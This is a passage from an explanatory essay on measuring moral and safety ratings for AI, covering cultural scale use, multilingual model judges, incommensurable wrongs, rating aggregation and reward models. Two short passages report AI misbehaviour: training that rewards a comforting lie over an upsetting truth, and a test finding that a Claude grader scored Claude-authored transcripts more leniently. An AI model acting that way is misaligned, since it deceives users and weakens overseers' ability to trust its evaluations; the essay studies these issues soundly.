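|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Country B | 3 | 5 | 7 |

People in country B rate the false sick day a point higher. But in both countries it falls halfway between the two vignettes, so the corrected ratings are the same. A more cautious version of the correction records only whether each person rates the sick day below, between or above the vignettes, so it doesn't assume that the steps of the scale are equal.

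The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the question of interest, and that everyone sees the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption is plausible when a health survey describes somebody who gets out of breath on the stairs. It is less plausible in ethics, where each vignette is itself a moral question. If people in country B really take all wrongdoing more seriously, the correction removes that difference and makes the countries appear to agree.

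Vignettes are therefore better at showing that two countries rank an act differently than at showing which is stricter overall. They work best when other evidence, such as similar choices when something is at stake, suggests that people in both countries see the cases alike. The linking acts that help keep batches comparable could also serve as vignettes if the developer translates them as carefully as the rest.

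### Labels for AI systems from many countries

Few safety datasets include the rater information needed to study this question. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The original researchers had analysed these with agreement statistics, simulations, averages, majority votes and regressions, none of which tests measurement invariance.

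Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones and asked whether a rater's zone helped to predict ratings of safety, toxicity or offensiveness. In six of the eight datasets it did, even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. On average, adding the zone to a model with no demographics explained only about 5% of the lasting differences in severity between raters, so most of that variation was among people from the same zone.

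In the simplest version of their model, belonging to a zone adds a fixed amount to every rating. As the equation for the blind spot shows, that amount could reflect a difference in moral views, in response style or in both.

The same doubt applies to their estimate that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a culturally uniform set of raters would probably label them safe when people with different cultural values find them unsafe. Some of those items surely offend people in one culture and not in another, but others may just be near the cut-off. For example, if items count as unsafe at 3 and one group rates everything half a point higher than another, an item that averages 2.7 in the second group will average 3.2 in the first and be labelled unsafe there. A developer may want to review both kinds of item, but needs local knowledge only for those that offend in one culture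 and not in another.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has the most raters of the eight datasets. In it, 4,309 people in 21 countries rated social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person rated 40 of about 4,500 comments, and each comment received ratings from at least three people in each of eight world regions. Ratings varied substantially between regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) also found regional differences, which remained after controlling for age, gender and socio-economic status.

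All the comments in D3CODE were in English, and raters had to report high proficiency in it. Companies usually collect labels this way, but it makes the effects of culture hard to separate from those of language, because people reading a second language may miss an insult or feel it less.

Raters seem to differ in how readily they admit confusion. Participants could answer that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans, Western Europeans and people in Oceania did so about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. Native speakers are unlikely to have understood less, so people in some regions probably gave ratings when they weren't sure what a comment meant. The researchers would have kept those ratings while discarding the "don't understand" answers.

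Half of the participants saw a definition of "extremely offensive" that mentioned profanity and hurtful words meant to insult a targeted person or group. A definition like this specifies which kinds of language count, but readers still have to judge what is "hurtful", and they may use different thresholds.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for AI risk in several languages and cultures, takes the opposite approach and makes the local standard explicit. Annotators from each region rate the harmfulness of a response on a five-point scale within an assigned cultural context. This suits a company that wants to know whether an answer is acceptable in Korea, but it makes averages from different regions hard to compare, because a 4 means "severe by the standards of this place". The regional groups are also narrower than the populations they are named after. The Hindi annotators all identified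 as Hindu and lived in four cities, and two thirds of the Korean annotators lived in Seoul.

### The language a judge reads and the language it writes

Invariance is also a problem for model judges, because one judge can work in dozens of languages. Ideally, scores should reflect the quality of the text, whatever its language (*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, 2026), but judges' scores often depend on the language too. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) found that 10% to 14% of decisions about general answer quality flipped when the language changed. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), agreement with judgments made in English tended to be lower for languages with little training text, although it was still 96.8% for Albanian.

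How much model judges agree about safety depends on the criterion as well as the language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly stably on whether a response refused a request about violence, but their agreement on cultural sensitivity was particularly weak. Judges are therefore least dependable on the criterion a developer would most want to check in many languages.

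In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tested moral verdicts by varying the language of the story separately from the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. Most tests change both together. They took 847 English dilemmas from the Reddit forum about who was at fault and 1,048 Chinese ones, translated each set into the other language, and told nine models which language to reason in. This gave four combinations of story language and reasoning language.

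In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

On the English dilemmas, changing the language of the reasoning moved the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the language of the story moved it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same (6.9 and 3.3). Most models were more lenient when the story and the reasoning were both in Chinese than when both were in English.

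The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to role-play. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Some models often did not follow instructions to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among those that did, the effect of the reasoning language on the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6 times that of the story language, rather than twice. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the differences but did not remove them.

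To find out what had changed, the researchers had five models score how far each dilemma involved care, loyalty and the other concerns, then used those scores in a regression to predict each judge's verdicts. The ranking of the concerns by their influence on the verdict stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main change was in the intercept, which represents the judge's general severity. This resembles a questionnaire with similar loadings but unequal intercepts.

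Li, Kang and De Bie describe this as a drift in calibration rather than values, and suggest that adjusting a judge's severity may be easier than retraining its priorities. For Claude Sonnet 4, changing either language moved the share of blaming verdicts by less than 3 points, yet up to 19% of its verdicts changed between conditions. Most of those changes must have cancelled out, some towards blame and some away from it, so adding a constant to the judge's severity in Chinese can't correct the errors in both directions.

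The English verdict isn't obviously the right one. The researchers point out that bilingual people also judge some dilemmas differently in a foreign language. A company might accept a model judge that is milder in Chinese if Chinese speakers are milder too, but the experiment didn't test whether they are.

### A model that speaks for a country

Some researchers ask a model to answer as a citizen of a particular country, hoping to avoid a survey. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with a moral questionnaire and measured the average gap between the models' answers and real people's. Across six models, the gap was 1.96 for Ireland, 1.54 for Egypt and 1.32 for Nigeria. The models are unlikely to understand Nigerian morals better than Irish ones. The gap for Nigeria may be smaller because a model that tends to give high ratings will look accurate for any country whose people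 also give high ratings, and Nigerians scored higher than the Irish on five of the six concerns on the MFQ-2.

Tests of invariance rely on differences between people. For example, people who value loyalty to their country should also tend to value loyalty to their team. Fifty answers from a model told only to be Egyptian differ by chance, so they contain no such pattern. To create one, a researcher has to vary the age, religion, education and politics of the people the model plays.

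*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) describes a test of this kind that treats real and simulated respondents as two groups and applies the same sequence of levels. If the structure matches, simulated answers fall into the same clusters as real ones. If the loadings also match, simulated data could show how a view relates to other variables. A developer could estimate a national average from the model only if the intercepts were equal as well.

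*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) argues that the invariance problem arises twice when a model answers a Lithuanian questionnaire, first because the model learned mostly from English and again because the questions are in Lithuanian. When the same simulated respondents answered in both languages, their answers correlated at 0.889 but differed by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is larger than the gap between Belgium and Mexico on purity.

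For a model judge that produces one number per act, a simpler check may be more useful. For each country, a developer could compare the model's ratings with local people's average ratings of the same acts:

$$\text{model's rating} = a + b \times \text{people's average}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every country, the model's errors don't distort comparisons between countries, and one correction works for all of them. But if $a$ is 0 for Belgium and 0.5 for Kenya, the model's ratings will show a moral difference where the two populations gave identical ratings. Checking this requires human ratings from every country the model is supposed to represent, at least for a sample of acts. The check doesn't separate moral differences from differences in how people use the scale, so if Belgians and Kenyans use it differently, a model that copies both perfectly will reproduce that difference.

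## Can one number represent a moral judgment with several parts?

A single rating could still capture too little of a moral judgment even if a developer solved every problem of translation and scale use. Suppose a landlord knows that a tenant's boiler is dangerous and leaves it running, while another man passes on a secret that his best friend told him in confidence. The landlord's act is mainly a harm, and the other man's is mainly a betrayal. Anyone who rates the wrongness of each act from 1 to 7 has to combine concerns about harm and betrayal into one number.

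People can give one number for a moral judgment with several parts, and they regularly do so on rating scales. The claim that their numbers put acts in a consistent order is stronger, and the claim that a number keeps the information its user needs is stronger still. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the next. For example, star ratings may rank hotels consistently, but a guest in a wheelchair can't learn from them whether a hotel has a lift.

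### What a number line requires

Let $x \succeq y$ mean that a rater considers act $x$ at least as wrong as act $y$. For a finite set of acts, there are numbers $f(x)$ such that

$$f(x) \ge f(y) \iff x \succeq y$$

exactly when the rater's ordering is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two acts, the rater considers at least one of them at least as wrong as the other, so "I can't compare them" is never the answer. Transitivity means that if $x$ is at least as wrong as $y$, and $y$ is at least as wrong as $z$, then $x$ is at least as wrong as $z$.

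The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so any ordering that numbers reproduce must be too. For the other direction, let each act's list be the acts in the set, itself included, that it is at least as wrong as, and let its score be the number of acts on that list. If $x \succeq y$, then by transitivity $x$'s list contains everything on $y$'s list, so $x$ scores at least as high. If $x$ is not at least as wrong as $y$, then by completeness $y$ is at least as wrong as $x$, so $y$'s list contains everything on $x$'s list. It also contains $y$ itself, which $x$'s list lacks, so $y$ scores higher.

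Murder, burglary and a white lie would get 3, 2 and 1. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would give the same order, so the result guarantees only an ordinal scale.

A judgment with several parts can fail to be transitive. For example, if three acts have scores for harm, dishonesty and disloyalty, a rater who calls one act worse than another when it is worse on more counts could rate A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A.

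| Act | Harm | Dishonesty | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a rater judges one act worse than another when it is worse on at least two of three counts, which are harm, dishonesty and disloyalty. Q is worse than P on dishonesty and disloyalty, R is worse than Q on harm and disloyalty, and P is worse than R on harm and dishonesty. The rater therefore judges Q worse than P, R worse than Q, and P worse than R, and giving each act a single number can't reproduce all three verdicts. A rater who added up the scores would avoid this cycle, because each act would have a single total.

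Separate ratings can't reveal such a circle. A rater who scores P, Q and R one at a time produces three numbers, which always fall into an order, possibly with ties. To find out whether the underlying judgments are transitive, researchers have to ask for comparisons.

### Acts that resist ranking

Completeness fails when two acts are not equally wrong but neither is worse than the other. Philosophers call such acts incommensurable, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* points out that giving each one a number cannot describe how they compare, even if the numbers are only meant to show order.

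The best-known argument that such cases exist is the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz sets out a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang that compares two artists, but it works equally well for wrongs. Suppose someone thinks that neither the landlord's act nor the friend's is worse, and the landlord then also takes £5 off the rent, which makes his conduct slightly better. If the original acts were equally wrong, the improved one would have to be less wrong than betraying the secret. But someone who couldn't rank the original pair will probably be no surer about the new one, so it seems that the original acts weren't equally wrong.

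*The small improvement argument* (2008) replies that this reasoning doesn't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Worse than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. If this is one, it is indeterminate whether the landlord's act is worse, whereas if the acts were incomparable, it would be false that either is worse and false that they are equal. The philosopher John Broome has argued that vagueness of this kind leaves no room for incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* doubts that argument and offers a formal model that allows both. It is also possible that one act is worse and the rater doesn't know which.

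The dispute matters less for measurement than for philosophy, because the rater has to give a number either way. If both acts get a 5, the dataset records a tie. But if the acts were really tied, the slightest improvement to either one should break the tie, and the rater in the example doesn't think it would.

Researchers could test for this by giving people the same choice many times, as the kidney experiments did. Suppose a person is evenly split on whether the landlord or the friend acted worse, but nearly always ranks the landlord without the discount as worse than the landlord with it. If each act had one number plus its own random noise, of the same size for every act, the person should also nearly always rank the friend as worse than the landlord with the discount. If they were still split, that model would be wrong, though the result wouldn't show whether the cause was incomparability,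 vagueness or ignorance.

Rabinowicz notes that vectors, which are lists of numbers, might still represent items that a single number can't. The landlord's act could be scored (6, 2) for harm and betrayal, and the friend's (3, 6). One act would count as worse only if it scored at least as high on both and higher on at least one, so these two acts would be unranked. This method therefore gives no guidance when someone must choose between them.

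Some stark moral views cause less trouble than they seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes what James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. An ordering like this can still be complete and transitive. If harm trumps rudeness, and both come in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score

$$11 \times \text{harm} + \text{rudeness}$$

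ranks every act correctly. But it needs 121 different values. On a 7-point scale, the differences in harm alone would use up all the room, and two acts that differed only in rudeness would usually get the same rating.

### Evidence for a single line

People take longer to compare two numbers or sizes when they are close together, so comparing 8 with 9 is slower than comparing 2 with 9 (the distance effect). They also tend to pick the larger of two large things faster than the smaller, and the smaller of two small things faster than the larger (the semantic congruity effect). *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude* found both effects when people compared all 190 pairs of 20 moral violations.

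The response times make it likely that people can place quite different wrongs on a single scale when asked, but they are weak evidence that a moral judgment has only one part. People can also quickly say which of two cars costs more, even though price depends on size, speed, age and much else.

In *Specks of Dirt and Tons of Pain*, Rottman and Young (2019) tested the idea of a common line differently. In three studies, 426 adults judged small and large doses of harm and impurity, with the dose worded the same way for both (for example, "occasionally" or "regularly"). The dose affected their condemnation of impure acts less than their condemnation of harms. This result could still be compatible with a single line, because an act of sacrilege may sit high on it whatever its size. But a developer can't assume that halving the offensive content of a response will improve its rating equally for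 every kind of offence.

The most direct evidence on transitivity comes from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which fitted three models to the moral choices of 28 people. In the weak utility model, each person has one fixed, transitive ranking, and their choices follow it with some noise. A stricter version allows very little noise. In the random utility model, a person's ranking can vary from one choice to the next but is always transitive.

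All 28 people's choices were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a ranking that varied. The low-noise version of the single ranking performed poorly, and a statistical comparison of the models favoured the varying ranking. So people's choices can be consistent enough to describe with numbers, if the numbers include a good deal of uncertainty. This fits the retest studies, in which people often changed their ratings after a week. Each person also had their own ranking, and the researchers describe the differences between people as extreme. For comparison, *Transitivity in health utility measurement* (Schmidt and Stolpe, 2011) found no substantial or systematic violations of transitivity when people chose between states of health.

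Twenty-eight people is a small sample, but a much larger experiment points to the same conclusion. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues gave 1,745 people a dilemma about a war whose winner is already certain. Bombing civilians would end the war sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice in 21 scenarios with different numbers at stake, then repeated the task with a change in who had supported the war or volunteered for it.

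The researchers checked the choices against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a consistency test from economics. Someone violates it if some of their choices imply that outcome $x$ is more right than $y$, while others imply that $y$ is at least as right as $x$, either directly or through a chain of other outcomes. Between 71% and 78% of people never violated it, depending on the version of the story. Simulated people who chose at random violated it a median of 61 times.

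Some of that consistency was automatic, since people who always spare every civilian, or always save the most lives, can't contradict themselves. But most people compromised at least some of the time, and 59% of those who did had no violations in the baseline version.

Choices that pass this test behave as if the person were maximising a single number. Guzmán and colleagues call it a rightness function, and fitted one to people's average choices:

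$$v = \alpha^{1/\sigma}\, c^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma}\, s^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

Here $c$ and $s$ are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. The parameter $\sigma$, which was about 2, sets how strongly people respond to the number of soldiers that each civilian death would save. The weight on civilians was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 0.61 when neither group was willing, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

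Those weights make a large difference. Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them, so that sacrificing 3 million civilians would save them all. Maximising $v$ spares about 1.0 million of those civilians under the lowest weight, 1.3 million under the middle one and 2.1 million under the highest.

The experiment is good evidence that people can trade one moral concern against another without contradicting themselves. But the resulting score isn't a fixed property of an outcome, since the same death toll gets a different score when the facts about consent change. Both concerns in this dilemma are also measured in human lives, and people may be less consistent when they trade concerns that don't share a unit, such as harm and betrayal.

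### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

So far the question has been whether people can put acts in order of wrongness. They may also be answering different questions with the same kind of number. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists measures that researchers have used for "moral judgment", including how bad an act is, whether it is permissible, how wrong it is and how much blame the person deserves. Malle sorts them into four kinds:

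| Kind of judgment | What people usually judge | Information they mainly use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (good or bad) | Anything | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgment (permissible, forbidden) | An intentional act that hasn't happened yet | The action |
| Wrongness | An intentional act that has happened | The action and the person's mental states |
| Blame | A person, for an intentional act or an accident | Outcome, cause, intention, reasons, and whether the person could have prevented it |

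Judgments about an outcome, an act and a person's blame can differ. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, the outcome is very bad, but few people would call the nurse's act morally wrong, and any blame depends on whether the nurse should have noticed.

Malle reports a trolley experiment in which 65% of one group said that switching the trolley was permissible. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of another group should have called switching it wrong, but 49% did. Malle also describes a study in which people thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but took the sex as a stronger sign of bad or abnormal character. Which of the two people got the lower rating would therefore depend on whether the act or the person was being rated.

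In other experiments, the choice of question made almost no difference to the ratings. Malle cites one in which ratings of "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were very similar, and another in which average ratings did not differ between five such terms. Malle suspects these studies hid the distinction by asking about acts that had already happened, which makes people answer a question about permissibility as if it were about wrongness, and by using graded scales for permissibility, which people normally treat as a yes-or-no matter.

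In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya suggest instead that earlier researchers chose the wrong cases. In a trolley dilemma, people who think the act is wrong also tend to think it is forbidden. Murray and colleagues wanted cases where someone has a right to do something but perhaps shouldn't. In one, an airline passenger refuses to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In another, someone doesn't offer a kidney to a cousin who will die without it.

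Across four experiments with 1,438 people, participants on average judged such acts wrong or bad, yet permissible. One experiment had two versions. In the version about good and bad, the selfish acts averaged about 36 out of 100 for goodness and 62 for permissibility, where 50 was the midpoint of both scales. In the version about right and wrong, the pattern was the same but the gap was smaller. The experiments used graded scales and acts that had already happened, so Malle's explanation for the earlier results can't fully account for the pattern.

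Averages don't prove that the same people judged the acts both bad and permissible. If half of the participants gave 15 for goodness and 40 for permissibility, and the other half gave 58 and 84, the averages would also be about 36 and 62, even though nobody gave both answers. The later experiments make it less likely that such a split fully explains the averages. In those experiments, only permissibility ratings were associated with beliefs about what the person had a right to do, and only wrongness ratings were associated with beliefs about whether a good or bad person would act that way.

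The acceptability scale for the lost wallet runs from "a clear moral violation" to "entirely acceptable or praiseworthy", so it mixes these questions. The passenger who keeps the seat is within their rights, which supports a 7, but is being unkind, which supports a lower rating. Someone who donates a kidney gets a 7, and so does someone who does nothing wrong all day. Two raters who agree completely about the passenger could give a 3 and a 7 because one was rating the unkindness and the other was rating the right to keep the seat.

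### Do ratings of acts fall into separate groups?

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together across people. If only one variable mattered, say how strict a person is in general, the correlation between the ratings of any two acts would be the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. For any four acts it would follow that

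$$r_{12}\, r_{34} = r_{13}\, r_{24}$$

because both sides equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Suppose acts 1 and 2 are cruel and acts 3 and 4 are disloyal. If ratings correlate at 0.6 within each kind and 0.2 across kinds, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.04. General strictness can't produce such numbers. Some people must be specially strict about cruelty and others about disloyalty.

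As the last section described, Belgian students said how much money it would take to make them do particular things, and a model with five separate concerns fitted their answers acceptably. That is some evidence that responses to specific acts have more than one dimension, though this fit alone doesn't show that a simpler model would fail. The students were also putting a price on doing the acts themselves, which is not quite the same as rating how wrong the acts are.

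The labels on the groups are also questionable. In *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?*, people rated violations of autonomy as more disgusting, and more tainting to the soul, than violations of purity. They typically judged purity violations that posed no threat to health as only slightly immoral, if at all. When most people rate an act at the bottom of the scale, its ratings vary little, and acts can end up in the same group because they are equally mild rather than because they raise the same concern.

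Even a clear set of five factors would describe differences between people, not parts of one person's judgment. Someone who cares only about loyalty can rank every act on a single scale, and so can someone who cares only about cruelty, but their rankings will differ. Averaging their ratings gives a third ranking that depends on how many people of each kind are in the sample.

People can say which concern an act mainly raises, and they largely agree about it. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators sorted 229 acts into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895) was much higher than the agreement on right and wrong in most of the moral-rating studies described earlier. A rating of wrongness doesn't record which concern an act raises, although this information is fairly easy to collect.

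### How the parts combine

A rater who reduces several considerations to one number must follow some rule, most obviously adding or averaging. Birnbaum (1972) tested both rules in *Morality Judgments*. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated pairs of misdeeds, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog. In the first experiment, 100 students rated 25 pairs. In the second, 38 students rated 64 pairs twice each. Another 81 students had rated the misdeeds one at a time.

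Under a constant-weight averaging model, a pair's rating is

$$w s_1 + (1-w)s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the values of the two acts on their own and $w$ is the weight on whichever comes first. Predictions from this kind of model correlated with the actual ratings at 0.938 in the first experiment and 0.952 in the second.

Despite those correlations, the model was wrong. It implies that replacing one act with a worse one should change the rating by the same amount whatever the other act is. But once one act was serious, it mattered much less how bad the other was, so the worse act counted for more than its fixed share. This pattern appeared in the individual ratings of 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment.

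Birnbaum checked whether students had run out of room at the "seriously wrong" end of the scale. The pattern remained after he removed the two worst acts, and after he changed the labels to leave more room at that end. Adding a term for the gap between the two acts, relative to their average, explained more than half of what the averaging model had left unexplained. Any rule in which worse acts lead to worse ratings would have produced a high correlation, so the correlation was a poor test of which rule people used.

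One of Birnbaum's explanations is that people have a more definite idea of how bad a serious act is than of how bad a mild one is, and rely more on the definite one. In one version of this idea, the weight on each act is inversely proportional to the variance of its possible values:

$$M = \frac{s_1/\sigma_1^2 + s_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

On Birnbaum's Thurstone scale, where lower is worse, poisoning the dog has a value of 0 and a spread of 1.00, and keeping a dime found in a telephone booth has a value of 5.50 and a spread of 1.81. A plain average would put the pair at 2.75. The formula puts it at about 1.29 because it gives poisoning the dog 77% of the weight. Serious acts may instead count for more because they call for punishment, or because they are rarer and so more informative about the person.

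Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test, the Moral Composition Arena, on ten language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose which of two people was morally better in 29,134 comparisons. Each person had done one act in some comparisons and two acts that raised different moral concerns in others. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and give more points for beating a stronger opponent.

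The sum of the ratings of two acts explained 73% of the variance in the ratings of people who had done both. Some of the remaining 27% must be noise, because each act and each two-act profile appeared in only about 15 comparisons per model. But noise would differ from model to model, and the unexplained part correlated at 0.565 between models on average, so a good part of it was systematic.

The clearest departure from addition was the extra weight given to extreme acts. The researchers compared people who combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong against people with two minor virtues. They classed running into a burning building to save a stranger as an extreme virtue, punching a friend in an argument as a minor wrong, and returning a lost wallet with its cash as a minor virtue. The two groups had almost identical summed ratings (2,119.0 and 2,120.1), but the people with the extreme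 virtue scored 35 points higher.

The effect is modest, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time under the standard Elo formula. But it appeared in all ten models and held up in several checks, including one that used human labels for how extreme the acts were. On the negative side, people with two minor wrongs ranked above people with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. This also suggests that the models gave extra weight to the extreme act, though the summed ratings of those groups were less closely matched.

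Birnbaum's students gave extra weight to the worse of two bad acts. The models did too, but they also gave extra weight to a very good act, and it isn't clear that people do. Twenty-five people answered ten of the comparisons. In five, one person's acts had a much higher total than the other's, and 91% of the participants' choices matched the models' overall preference. The other five compared an extreme virtue and a minor wrong with two minor virtues. There, only 62% of choices matched, and the margin of error includes an even split, while all ten models favoured the same side each time. A model judge may consistently apply one rule for combining good and bad acts where people are divided.

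Neither experiment can distinguish adding from averaging, because everyone being compared had committed the same number of acts. The difference matters when the number varies. Raters who add up wrongs would rate a man who poisons a dog and keeps a dime slightly worse than one who only poisons the dog, while raters who average them would rate him much better. A judge that averages over everything in a long AI response could likewise score a dangerous instruction better when harmless advice surrounds it.

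### When the weights decide the answer

The landlord and the friend show how much can depend on the weights. Give each act a score for harm and a score for betrayal, where higher is worse, and combine them in two ways:

| Act | Harm | Betrayal | 0.7 harm, 0.3 betrayal | 0.4 harm, 0.6 betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the dangerous boiler | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| B: the friend's secret | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

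A is worse with the first set of weights and B is worse with the second. If $w$ is the weight on harm, A scores $2 + 4w$ and B scores $6 - 3w$, so the ranking reverses at $w = 4/7$, or about 0.57. Two people who agree on the facts and on how harmful and disloyal each act is can still rank the acts in opposite orders if they weight harm differently.

Averaging a panel's ratings hides the disagreement. If half the members use one set of weights and half use the other, A averages 4.2 and B averages 4.35. The panel appears to find the acts about equally wrong, though every member thinks one is clearly worse. Someone who sees only a score of 4.8 also can't tell whether it belongs to a harmful act or a disloyal one.

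None of this matters if one act is worse on every count. An act with 7 for harm and 7 for betrayal is worse than both A and B with any weights. A single score is also fairly harmless if the parts rise and fall together across the acts in question. Suppose that harm and betrayal scores vary equally widely, and calculate how closely the two weighted totals in the table would agree:

| Correlation between harm and betrayal | Correlation between the two weighted totals |
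|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.84 |
| -0.5 | 0.59 |

The choice of weights for harm and disloyalty usually makes little difference to the ranking when the most harmful acts also tend to be the most disloyal, but it matters a great deal if those acts tend to be the least disloyal. A developer can check this by scoring the parts separately on a sample of real responses and seeing whether any reasonable weights change the order of the responses.

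A single number may not represent the parts well for long if it is used as a training target. In an ordinary batch of AI responses, the dishonest ones may also be the harmful ones, so a single number ranks them well. But training that rewards the total can favour responses that gain on one part by giving up a little on another, such as a comforting lie in place of an upsetting truth. As those responses become more common, scores on the parts no longer rise and fall together, and the ranking begins to depend on the weight given to each part.

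A single score also does little damage when it serves one decision and the people who rely on it have agreed on the weights. If a team can read only 50 of 5,000 flagged responses, ranking them by a rough total is better than not ranking them. Using the same score for another purpose can cause problems. An engineer who wants to fix the responses has to know whether they are cruel, dishonest or disloyal, and a 4.8 doesn't contain that information, however reliable the rating is.

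## How should ratings be collected, combined and reported when they train or test a model?

Training can't recover what a score leaves out, because the score is usually all the training algorithm receives. Some developers use a judge's score directly as the reward, as in the constitution-based training described in the first section. Others ask people or model judges to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and then have to turn those choices into numbers.

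### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than the other answer, raters choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, they choose it 88% of the time. The developer trains a reward model, usually another language model, to give scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, and reinforcement learning uses these scores to make the model being trained more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

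Adding 10 to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no fixed zero point. They can show that raters prefer A to B, but not whether either answer is acceptable.

An answer's lead in reward reflects how reliably raters choose it, not how much they care. If a share $p$ of raters choose A, the matching lead is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 99% of raters slightly prefer a polite answer to a curt one, the polite answer's lead is 4.6. If 80% choose an answer because they think it will prevent a serious injury, while 20% choose one that keeps a friend's secret, the lead is only 1.4, less than a third of the lead for politeness.

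A split of 60% to 40% likewise gives a lead of 0.41 whether every rater is undecided or two groups hold firm, opposing views. Telling these cases apart requires repeated choices from the same people, as in the kidney experiments.

### From a judge's scores to a benchmark result

The meaning of a benchmark result depends on how its scores are combined. On its Alignment blog, OpenAI describes how it measures compliance with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. OpenAI collects five scores, takes the median and converts it to a pass or fail, with the cut-off between 5 and 6.

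Taking the median limits the effect of one stray score, and using a pass rate avoids assuming the steps of the scale are equal. But converting the median to a pass or fail treats a 1 and a 5 alike, and the result is unstable near the cut-off. If the grader gives a response a 5 in 55% of runs and a 6 in the rest, the median of five runs is a 6 about 41% of the time, so the same response would pass some evaluations and fail others.

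Averages can also hide rare high scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model averages 1.09 if 9% of its transcripts get a 2 and the rest get a 1, or if 1% get a 10 and the rest get a 1. Anthropic cautions in its September 2026 system card that very low scores in some misuse categories largely reflect how willing a model is to give slight help, not how severe the help is. A reader who worries about catastrophes needs the number of high scores as well as the average.

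Both companies describe checks on their judges. OpenAI reviews disagreements by hand to see whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. This is better than assuming the human label is right, but reviewing only disagreements misses mistakes that graders and people share.

Anthropic tested whether Claude models grade other Claude models leniently. It gave them transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes saying that Claude had produced them and sometimes that another frontier model had. On a 10-point scale, Mythos 5.1 scored the same transcripts 0.1 points more leniently when told that the author was Claude. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind, so the audit's judge, the earlier Mythos 5, presumably had little or none. Such a bias would mostly cancel out when Claude models are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with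 a competitor's models. A judge without this bias can still be harsher or milder than people, which this test doesn't measure.

The card also lists blind spots in the audit. For example, simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, and most of the conversations are in English. These blind spots concern which behaviour the audit brings out, not how accurately the judge scores it.

*SpecEval* (2025) proposes that, at minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's published guidelines when the company's own judge model does the scoring. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the two models may misread a guideline in the same way.

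### How many raters are enough?

Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for the number of raters gives

$$k = \frac{R(1-r)}{r(1-R)}$$

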